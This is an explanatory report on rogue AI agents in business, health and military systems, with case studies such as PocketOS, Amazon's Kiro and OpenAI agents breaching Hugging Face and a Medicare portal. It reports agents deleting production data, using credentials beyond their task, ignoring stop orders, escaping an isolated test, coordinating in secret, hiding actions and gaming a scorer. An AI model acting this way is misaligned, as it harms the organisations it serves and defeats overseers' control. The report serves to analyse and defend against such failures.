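# Rogue AI agents in critical infrastructure: risks to business, medical and military systems, and how they are contained

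## What an AI agent can do inside an essential service, and what counts as rogue

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions through software tools to reach a goal, without a person directing each step. A chatbot stops once it has produced an answer, whereas an agent can go on to send an email, change a database record or restart a server. By 2026 banks, hospitals, software companies and armed forces were trying out agents, mostly for office work. An agent goes rogue when it acts outside its mandate, meaning the task, limits and permissions that the people responsible intended it to have. How much harm follows depends largely on which systems the agent can reach. A wrong instruction to a payment system or a wrong change to a hospital's medication records can do far more harm than a wrong entry in a meeting calendar.

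### The loop

There is no agreed definition of an agent, so any count of agents depends on the definition used. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or calling another program. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies in May 2026, also requires that the system work without continuous human intervention, plan ahead, and pursue objectives that its instructions leave partly open. The agencies break such a system into incoming information, a measurable goal, a model that selects the next action, tools, privileges (what the system technically allows the agent to read, change or delete) and metrics its designer uses to judge it.

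In a hypothetical example, an online retailer sets up an agent to resolve delivery complaints, and a customer writes that her parcel never came. Software passes the model the complaint, the refund policy and a list of available tools, and the model requests an order lookup. Ordinary program code checks that the agent is allowed to do this, then runs the lookup. The result, that the courier left the parcel with a neighbour on Tuesday, goes back into the model, which writes a message asking the customer to try next door. She replies that the neighbour is away, and the cycle repeats. The model requests a $40 refund, the code checks the agent's permissions again, the payment system pays the refund, and the agent closes the complaint.

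Nobody wrote that sequence of steps in advance. Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* explains that conventional software follows instructions a programmer wrote beforehand, while an agent plans as it works and may change its plan when it meets an obstacle. The shop's mandate covers refunds for lost parcels, but the agent's privileges may well let it refund any order, of any size. Rogue actions are often ones that the software permits but nobody wanted.

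### Error, unauthorised means, manipulation

An agent can leave its mandate by mistake, by pursuing its goal through means that nobody authorised, or because an outsider manipulates it.

Suppose a company instructs an agent to maximise its servers' uptime, the share of time they are running. Security updates usually need a reboot, which counts as downtime, so the agent disables them. Uptime improves and the dashboard shows no problem, but the servers become vulnerable to more known attacks each week. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use this example to illustrate specification gaming, in which an agent meets the literal terms of its goal but defeats its purpose. This can happen without the model misunderstanding anything about servers. The goal omitted the need to keep them secure, which a human administrator would have taken for granted, and the agent had the privileges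 to disable the updates.

An agent can also disable updates by mistake. For example, an administrator writes "hold updates until the weekend", and the agent switches them off permanently. The agencies treat this kind of misread intent as a separate and common risk. An attacker could cause the same result through prompt injection, by planting a sentence in a web page the agent will read that says the updates are faulty and must stay off. In a scenario from the agencies, a malicious insider asks a patching agent to install an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, even if the person asking has no authority to order the deletion.

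Manipulation is largely a familiar problem, because defenders have long practice against hostile people. Error and the use of unauthorised means can happen without an attacker, even in a well-defended organisation. Most of the risk specific to rogue agents comes from these two. The word "rogue" is disputed, and it does not imply malice or independent will.

Those two are hard to tell apart from outside. Loris Degioanni, chief technology officer of the security company Sysdig, told Live Science that every unstated assumption in an instruction leaves room for interpretation, and that an observer can hardly tell interpretation from autonomy. He has a point, since in the uptime case one could just as easily blame whoever wrote the goal. The distinction doesn't affect estimates of the damage, because the updates are off either way, but it matters for preventing a repeat. Clearer wording may fix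 a misreading, but an agent working to a badly chosen metric may find another shortcut.

### Separate sectors, shared suppliers

Critical infrastructure means services whose disruption would seriously harm public safety, the economy or national security. The US legal definition dates from 2001 and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*, covers both physical and virtual systems, so both a dam and a payment network can qualify. *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists 16 sectors, including health care, financial services, energy, information technology and the defence industrial base.

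These sectors depend on one another, as IEEE's *Critical Infrastructure* explains. A hospital needs electricity for its ventilators, a network to open patient records and working payments to buy drugs. A bank and a military logistics office need the same electricity and network.

Computing has even fewer suppliers. The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that the University of Cambridge ran with the Bank for International Settlements, the International Monetary Fund and others, found that three cloud providers serve more than 80% of the financial industry. Of the firms that responded, 76% use OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's. Google also supplies the US military. *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026) announced the company's agent-building tool for the Pentagon's unclassified networks. Sharing a supplier connects organizations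 less closely than sharing a machine, and a fault in one customer's account does not necessarily affect another's. But a bad model update or a large cloud failure could affect a bank, a hospital and a military headquarters on the same day.

### What a fault costs

The damage from a rogue agent, or from any automation that repeats an action, follows roughly from four quantities:

loss = actions per minute × harm per action × minutes until stopped + cost of recovery

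Harm per action is an average over all actions, good and bad. It equals the share of actions that go wrong multiplied by the cost of one wrong action. The numbers below are invented examples for paying supplier invoices, and recovery costs $1,000 in every case.

| Invented case | Actions per minute | Share wrong | Cost of a wrong action | Minutes until stopped | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human clerk | 0.5 | 2% | $200 | 120 | $1,240 |
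| Agent | 60 | 1% | $200 | 120 | $15,400 |
| Agent, half the errors | 60 | 0.5% | $200 | 120 | $8,200 |
| Agent, half the speed | 30 | 1% | $200 | 120 | $8,200 |
| Agent, narrower privileges | 60 | 1% | $100 | 120 | $8,200 |
| Agent, stopped sooner | 60 | 1% | $200 | 60 | $8,200 |
| Agent, broad privileges | 60 | 1% | $20,000 | 120 | $1,441,000 |

The agent is twice as accurate as the clerk but loses twelve times as much before anyone steps in. It pays 7,200 invoices in that time against the clerk's 60, so its loss per invoice is lower. The terms multiply, so halving the speed, the error rate, the cost of a mistake or the time before someone steps in halves the loss. Privileges vary more than any other term. An agent that can pay only small invoices and one that can empty the account may run on the same model, with the same error rate.

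An average error rate also doesn't show how errors are distributed. A tired clerk makes scattered mistakes, but an agent that misreads a rule may misapply it every time. If the error rate rises from 1% to 100%, the loss reaches $1,441,000 even at $200 a mistake.

The formula works poorly when a single action, such as deleting a database, does all the damage. Speed then hardly matters, and the result depends almost entirely on harm per action and recovery. The formula also cannot add a delayed surgery to a late payment. A hospital has to measure harm in something other than money.

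"Minutes until stopped" also has to be measured carefully. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, argues that researchers usually measure how well a detector works, while an operator needs to know how long unsafe behaviour lasts before someone contains it. That interval includes checking the alert, working out what it means, escalating it, getting a decision, acting, and confirming that the action worked, so a fast alarm helps little if the only person with authority to act is unavailable.

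Human approval, a rule that a person must accept a proposed action before the agent carries it out, slows the agent to human speed, but people tend to loosen the rule. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% among users with 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for beginners, so they had not stopped watching. But an interruption comes after the agent has started to act. The median stretch of unattended work was about 45 seconds, but in early January 2026 the longest 0.1% of stretches exceeded 45 minutes, which is long enough for an agent working at machine speed to take a great many actions.

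Each of the following mechanisms makes one term of the formula worse.

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It lengthens the time it takes to stop a faulty agent, because the person best placed to notice the fault has come to trust the system.

In a common-mode failure, many systems fail together because they share a component, model or rule. If 50 organisations run the same faulty model, harmful actions per minute multiply by 50, and a backup that uses the same model fails too.

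A cascade is a failure that spreads because each failed part adds load to the remaining parts or sends them bad information. Harm per action then grows over time, so the loss accelerates instead of staying steady as in the formula.

There is little evidence that AI causes failures to cascade across sectors. Of the 226 sources in their review, Thapa and colleagues found only 23 that dealt with the spread of failures between systems, compared with 157 on new capabilities for attack and defence. They consider cross-sector cascades plausible and potentially severe, but acknowledge that there are few observed cases. Cascades in power grids and markets are well documented, but the automation behind them was mostly older and simpler.

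### How far agents have spread

Official statistics mostly count AI of any kind, so a firm that drafts advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as one whose agent pays invoices. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used a US Census Bureau survey to estimate that 18% of American firms used AI in some business function around the turn of the year, or 32% when larger employers count for more. Production, distribution and sourcing were among the functions least likely to use it. Only about 10% of the businesses approached replied. Use has grown since. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which the consultancy Kent Applied compiled from Census data, puts it at 24.6% of all US businesses, and 27.6% of those in health care and social assistance, in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. The counting method affects the figure more than this growth does. The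 Federal Reserve (2026) compared estimates for late 2025 that ranged from 18% to 78%, depending on the survey and on whether it weighted firms by their workforce.

Finance has the best figures on agent adoption. Garvey and colleagues report that 52% of the financial firms in their survey were adopting agents, with 29% still at the pilot stage and 23% beyond it. Newer financial technology firms were ahead of traditional institutions, 57% to 45%. These figures are self-reported and don't show whether the agents can move money. Britain has no official figures as recent. The adoption figure in the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* comes from 2024 findings. A new Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey asks about agents and took responses until 31 July, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

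Hospitals are much further behind, and nearly all the figures on them come from companies with something to sell. The most informative are in Becker's Hospital Review's *43% of healthcare leaders piloting agentic AI*, which reports that 43% of American health executives were piloting or testing agents, 3% had any in live workflows, and a third had no plans to explore them within two years. Microsoft ran that study with the Health Management Academy, and because Microsoft sells agents, the low figure is easier to believe. Becker's Hospital Review's *85% of healthcare leaders plan to boost agentic AI investment* reports a far higher figure from the consultancy Deloitte. In its survey of 100 technology executives, half of them from insurers' health plans, 61% were "building or implementing" agent projects, a description that covers many projects that don't involve patient records. Pennic (2026),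 in *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI*, relays two claims for which the only source is Imprivata, a seller of access-control software: 72% of health organisations have AI in use that nobody approved, and 88% are preparing for agents.

The military figures are probably the easiest to misread, because the totals are large but use per agent and per person is low. *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks* (Breaking Defense, 2026) cites an unnamed official who said staff had built over 103,000 agents in less than five weeks and run them 1.1 million times, or about 11 times per agent. The tool is open to all 3 million personnel, according to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, so the reported 180,000 uses a week come to roughly one for every 17 people. The agents work on unclassified material, mostly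 drafting reports and summarising documents, and a person is supposed to review each draft. Fortune reported in June 2026 that fewer than half of the department's employees were using AI tools and that the quality of the work remained unproven.

The closest thing to a direct measurement of agent activity across all sectors is Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from its customers' traffic in late 2025 and early 2026. Software engineering made up almost half. Finance, customer service and other business uses each made up a few per cent at most. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% looked irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 calls. The company's example of one is an email to a customer. The sample covers only one vendor's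 traffic, and the vendor's own model classified the calls without access to what customers had built around it.

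## Coding agents that damaged live business systems: Amazon's Kiro and PocketOS

Software engineering made up almost half of the agent activity that Anthropic measured, and it has produced some of the best-documented accidents. A coding agent writes and runs programs, often under the login of the engineer who started it, so it has that engineer's permissions. These are mostly harmless on a test copy of a system, but on a production system, the live one that customers or staff depend on, they can let an agent delete a company's data in seconds.

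### Thirteen hours without Cost Explorer

For about 13 hours in mid-December 2025, some customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, could not use Cost Explorer, a tool that shows them what they are spending on AWS. The outage affected one region in mainland China. The exact day is not public, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) gives an approximate date of 15 December.

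The Financial Times broke the story in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, engineers had let Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon launched in July 2025, make "certain changes". The early coverage doesn't support later claims that the job was a minor bug fix. Kiro then determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers, settings and data that a service runs on. Engineers often do this with test copies, because starting again can be quicker than untangling a bad configuration, but a live service stays down until the rebuild finishes.

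Two checks might have prevented the deletion. Amazon told TechRadar (*Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*) that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts. Amazon's usual protocol also called for a second person to approve such changes. But Futurism's *Internal Saboteur* reports that, according to employees, the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them operator-level permissions. Employees also said the engineers went ahead without the second approval.

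In its replies, Amazon doesn't say whether Kiro asked for permission and an engineer agreed, or whether somebody had turned off the permission request. An engineer's agreement would look like automation bias, while turning off the request would be a choice somebody made in advance, and a company would prevent the two differently.

### What Amazon disputes

Amazon published a reply the next day, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and arguing that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. It added that the event affected one of hundreds of services, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. The two accounts overlap a good deal.

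| Point | Employees, through the Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | Cost Explorer, in parts of mainland China | One service in one region |
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Kiro's part | Chose to delete and recreate the environment | A "coincidence that AI tools were involved" |
| Permissions | Operator-level | Broader than expected |
| Second approval | Engineers did without it | Mandatory since the incident |
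| Other outages | At least one more | None that affected AWS |

Amazon does not deny in its reply that Kiro deleted the environment. The company calls the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, which in effect concedes that engineers were using one. Both sides accept that the permissions were too wide. They mainly disagree about whether the permissions or the agent's choice should count as the cause.

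Whether there was a second outage is disputed, and the evidence is poor. The Standard places both outages in December, while Engadget reports that the employees spoke of "recent months". Amazon told TechRadar it had added safeguards "following these events", and Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* reports that the company described the incidents as relatively minor. In a longer reply, Amazon then called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". The plural "events" in a press statement proves very little, and the denial doesn't rule out an incident that customers never noticed.

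The damage was small by any account, largely because Cost Explorer is a reporting tool. Neither version suggests that Kiro would have acted differently on a service that handles payments. The worst AWS outage of that autumn, a 15-hour failure in October 2025, disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and Amazon's own Alexa. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software, and no AI agent was involved.

A similar dispute arose in March 2026. Fortune (2026) described four high-severity incidents on Amazon's retail website in a single week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that internal documents first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that somebody removed the reference before the meeting to discuss them. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that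 its cause was an engineering team's error, which Amazon's systems allowed to spread too far. "AI-assisted" can also mean that a model helped write code that people then released, which may be a serious quality problem but isn't evidence of a rogue agent.

### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

The deletion at PocketOS is easier to reconstruct, because the founder and the hosting company both published accounts and agree on most of the mechanics. PocketOS is a small business whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, mainly for car-rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026 it had a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at work in staging, a test copy of its system. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

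1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with login details, during a routine task.
2. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.
3. It went looking for an API token, a string of characters that serves as a password between programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.
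4. It sent Railway one deletion request with the token. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.

The volume held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups, because Railway kept them in the same place. The most recent copy Crane could find was three months old.

The next morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect vehicles, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of the newest customers were missing from the restored database, though the payment company Stripe was still billing them. He expected that mismatch to take weeks to fix.

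Crane wrote this before the data came back. Railway later recovered the database, Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote in the company's public reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He explains that the agent's request had only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disasters. Crane has confirmed the recovery too, 6abc reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. In terms of the loss formula, recovery mattered far more than speed. The known damage is about 30 hours of disruption, a great deal of manual work and some accounts to reconcile, and Crane's post doesn't estimate the loss in money.

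The two companies disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to a single project, and that this one had access to the whole account. He concedes that Railway's process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required. If he is right that narrower tokens existed, PocketOS could have avoided the problem, but only by noticing a distinction that Railway had not made obvious.

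Railway also knew about the missing safeguard before the PocketOS deletion. Anyone who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a program's deletions could not be undone. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help after losing a volume this way on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. After the PocketOS case, Railway (2026) extended the 48-hour window to deletions by programs and cited the agent as the reason.

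Crane emphasizes what he calls the agent's confession, a text it produced when he asked for an explanation. The text listed the safety rules the agent had broken and stated that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will usually produce a fluent explanation whether or not it matches the computation that led to the mistake. The agent's use of the token is better established, since Railway independently describes the agent finding it on the user's machine.

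If the explanation is accurate, the case combines two ways an agent can exceed its mandate. The agent was wrong about which data it was deleting, and it used a credential nobody had given it for the job. Even if it had deleted only staging data, using that credential would have been unacceptable, and the deletion would have gone beyond what PocketOS asked for.

### Written instructions that failed to stop an agent

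PocketOS had told its agent in writing not to run destructive commands. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-conference business SaaStr, had relied on the same kind of protection in July 2025 while building a product with an agent from Replit, a coding platform. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software, but the agent wiped the production database and destroyed more than 1,200 records. The Japanese trade site @IT reports in *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」* (roughly, "I stopped it 11 times and the production database still vanished") that the agent was told eleven times not to make changes, and that it treated recreating the tables as the "cleanest" fix. This account is second-hand, so the count should be treated with some caution. As in the Kiro case, the agent treated a live system as something to clear away and rebuild.

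In early 2026 an agent began deleting email in bulk from the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, although she had told it not to act without her approval. According to *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026), it continued despite repeated orders to stop, until she shut it down. The article is an opinion piece by a campaigner for a global halt to advanced AI development, and it doesn't establish how much email she lost or whether she recovered it. PocketOS had no time to intervene, but Yue's case shows that even someone who notices the fault at once may still be unable to stop an agent if the only way to do so is to send the model another message.

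An instruction in ordinary language becomes part of the text the model uses to choose its next action, so it may make a deletion less likely but can't block one. A permission check can block a deletion because it runs outside the model. Crane similarly argued that a supplier's instructions to its model cannot be the only layer of safety.

### When a permission error is also an AI failure

Amazon's defence works well for some accidents. In July 2026 the software engineer Bruno Lemos asked GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, to generate sample data for local testing. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent ran the project's test suite and then a clean-up step, which emptied a table of users in the production database. The project's setting for the test database pointed to the production one, so a person running the same tests would probably have emptied the table too.

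In a similar incident, Claude Code destroyed the engineer Alexey Grigorev's live website and years of course data. Because of a setup mistake on his new laptop, the automation could not distinguish real systems from those that were safe to delete. He recovered the data with help from AWS. Nolan quotes him as saying that he had "over-relied" on the agent and, by letting it carry out the changes from start to finish, had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

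The defence fits PocketOS much less well. The over-powerful token made the deletion possible, but it had sat harmlessly in a file until an agent went looking for a credential. An employee with a staging login problem could have done the same, but it would be odd, and most employers would ask about the employee's decision as well as the token.

Kiro falls somewhere between these cases because the public accounts don't make clear what the engineers asked it to do. Amazon's explanation would be nearly complete if they had asked for a rebuild. If they had asked for a small repair, the deletion was a poor choice that the permissions failed to block. The second reading is more likely on the employees' account, which Amazon has not rebutted on this point. In that case, the incident was both an access failure and an AI failure, and the agent still contributed to it even if, as Amazon argues, a person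 could have made the same mistake.

OpenAI responded more candidly to a run of similar complaints. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes several users who lost data, including the investor Matt Shumer, who reported losing nearly all the files on his Mac. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who explained that in most of the cases the company had investigated, users had turned on full access without the usual protections. In those cases, he said, the model tried to redefine the setting that identifies the user's home folder so that it could use a temporary one, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. Because this explanation identifies both the users' settings and the model's error, it suggests a fix for each.

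Amazon's immediate remedy is the same whichever label is right. Narrower permissions or a second approval could have stopped the deletion, and the company has made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

The label matters more for deciding what to fix next. A company that blames only a misconfigured role can correct that role and stop there. But if the agent tends to delete things it could repair, Amazon needs to check every role an engineer might lend it, and other companies that subscribe to Kiro need to check their permissions too. Amazon had also set a target for 80% of its developers to use Kiro each week, so even a slight tendency to delete things unnecessarily would have had many chances to appear.

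Peer review may also protect less than it appears to. @IT reports an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 testers, in which the company replaced one permission request during a coding session with a plainly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, a separate program that checks each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it sells the product that contains the classifier, which it made the default on several subscription plans in August 2026. A colleague reviewing a single proposed change might also do better than someone approving their fiftieth request of the day. Still, an unnamed Amazon engineer told Nolan that people had become so reliant on AI that they had essentially stopped reviewing the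 code.

The dispute over blame has spread beyond the software business. In October 2026 a Swedish newspaper's sources said that an agent with access to a production company's server had deleted the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge*, a television competition. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor". TV4 has kept the details private, so outsiders can't tell whether an agent acted on its own or a person ordered the deletion. The backups had also failed, so the producers had to re-edit the season from raw footage.

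### Why 44 incidents do not give a rate

Krueger argues that three striking incidents in three weeks make a pattern. They might, but three incidents in a few thousand uses of an agent would mean something different from three in a billion. Calculating a failure rate requires a consistent count of failures and a count of the occasions when one could have happened, and public collections of agent incidents provide neither.

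The most careful of them is METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gathered the cases for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* repeated the figure in July 2026. Readers could easily mistake it for a count of accidents in the wider world.

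Judging by their sources, the 44 cases include neither Kiro nor PocketOS. Eighteen come from METR's own tests of models' abilities, where METR found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating and kept the ones that looked most interesting after a quick review. Of the 24 from public documents, 21 are from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) and three are from an OpenAI blog post. Participating companies shared the other two anonymously.

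The mix of sources also makes it useless for ranking companies. Anthropic's models appear often partly because Anthropic publishes detailed accounts of their misbehaviour, and a developer that published nothing would contribute no public cases. METR excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which removes one source of exaggeration. METR also says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or never caught.

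The collection is better evidence of what agents can do. In 25 cases the agent exceeded its task and took steps to avoid detection or hide its actions. In five of the 44, the concealment could have fooled a user who looked more closely. METR found no case of an agent effectively disabling its monitoring or erasing the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents. That conclusion covers only the incidents METR knows about, and an agent that erased its traces would be less likely to appear on the list.

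Counts of public complaints are similarly hard to interpret. The Loss of Control Observatory, which monitors posts on the social network X, found more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the June figure, according to the newsletter AInauten. Agents may have become less reliable, but it could also be that more people were using them, or that the publicity around OpenAI's file deletions encouraged others to post.

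Anthropic has come closer to measuring a rate. According to @IT, it re-examined usage data for harmful operations that users had not requested and that were at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database. The share was 6.3% when people approved actions by hand and 2.4% with the automatic classifier. @IT doesn't specify whether these are shares of sessions, of actions or of a smaller group that Anthropic had selected as risky, so the figures can't be turned into a number of accidents per company or per year.

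## Agents that reached other organisations: the Hugging Face and Medicare portal incidents

Amazon and PocketOS had chosen to use the agents that damaged their systems. In June and July 2026, agents running inside OpenAI broke into two organisations that had not chosen to use them. One was Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The other was Hugging Face, a company whose website AI developers use to share models and datasets. The Medicare breach happened first, but the public did not learn of it until two months after the attack on Hugging Face.

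### Hugging Face, July 2026

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. An agent passes by retrieving a piece of data, known as a flag, from a target program. OpenAI turned some safeguards off to see the models' full abilities, and ran the test in an environment that should have had no route to the internet. The agents were supposed to hack, but only the targets in the test. The isolation failed, and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent did most of what followed, with GPT-5.6 Sol playing a smaller part.

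The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs begin leaving each other messages, and some reach the internet. An internal team notices some of this. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advise that it need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service. They take it offline. |
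| 7 July | Security tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
| 19–20 July | A separate alert leads OpenAI to its own agents. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model. |
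| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report. METR and Redwood Research publish theirs. |

The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. By 13 July, about 1,200 of them had found the message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 later joined the attack. The agents that started looking for a way to cheat had usually been assigned an impossible task, because the test's developers had included some weaknesses that nobody could exploit.

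The 700 failures were not independent, because new agents read what earlier ones had worked out and some agents assigned work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found nine that had received assignments traceable to a single coordinating agent. A safety estimate that multiplied one agent's chance of misbehaving by the number of agents would not have accounted for this influence between agents, just as it would not account for a common-mode failure.

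The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, although early coverage described them as searching for the answers. METR concluded that the agents could already produce the answers within hours of setting up the board. The agents' reasoning indicates that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained each flag. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without touching Hugging Face.

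The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and, in under 13 hours, went from controlling one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They took credentials, four private code repositories and some internal data, including a 731 MB private file from a user's account. In one case an agent copied a small part of a private dataset into a public one. The agents also misused customers' accounts or applications at two other hosting providers, but OpenAI found no evidence of wider damage to either.

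Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, and the company verified that the software it distributes was clean. A corrupted model could have harmed everyone who downloaded it. Hugging Face published the notice only days after the attack, though, while it was still checking whether customer or partner data had been affected. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or on the availability of its products.

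Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using monitoring software in which a language model sorts the alerts. The attack ran over a weekend, and the company has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This change suggests that the response to this attack was slower.

OpenAI was slower to understand what had happened. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Its alert two days later concerned agents attacking its own infrastructure. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that OpenAI connected its agents to the breach only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. There is little sign that OpenAI's staff ended the attack. Activity fell after many of the agents'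 runs stopped early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why they stopped.

METR's figures are estimates. OpenAI chose the period that METR could examine and excluded the earlier training incidents and its own response from the investigation. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR states that the text notes any redaction important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts to review and left much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

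### The Medicare statistics portal, June 2026

OpenAI had asked the agent that breached the Medicare portal to research medical spending, an ordinary task unrelated to security. It was an internal agent without the safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), a government statistics body, and failed. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website run by Services Australia, at around 4 or 5 a.m. on Friday 19 June, Canberra time. It was still 18 June in the United States, which probably explains the earlier date in some reports.

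The agent retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI told Services Australia by email that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. ICT&health, a Dutch trade publication, reports that the agent did retrieve login credentials, which contradicts OpenAI's email.

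The accounts do not conflict about patient data. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* cites officials who said that the portal contains statistics but no individual medical information, and that the underlying Medicare systems were not compromised. This limited the harm, but it does not show that the agent would have avoided patient records, because the portal it broke into happened to have none.

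OpenAI took 83 days to tell the Australian government about the breach. A review of billions of agent runs had identified it by 12 August, but the company waited another 29 days. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the message until the following afternoon. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 23 September, according to *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals* (Zimmermann, 2026).

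OpenAI apologised publicly the following week. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as conceding that OpenAI "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner". He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

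Waiting for certainty left the portal open to anyone else who found the same way in, because Services Australia could not fix a weakness it didn't know about. Such a wait is somewhat reasonable when a company is sorting through billions of runs. OpenAI went public about the Hugging Face attack a day after linking its agents to it. Hugging Face had already announced the breach by then, so OpenAI had much less to gain by waiting.

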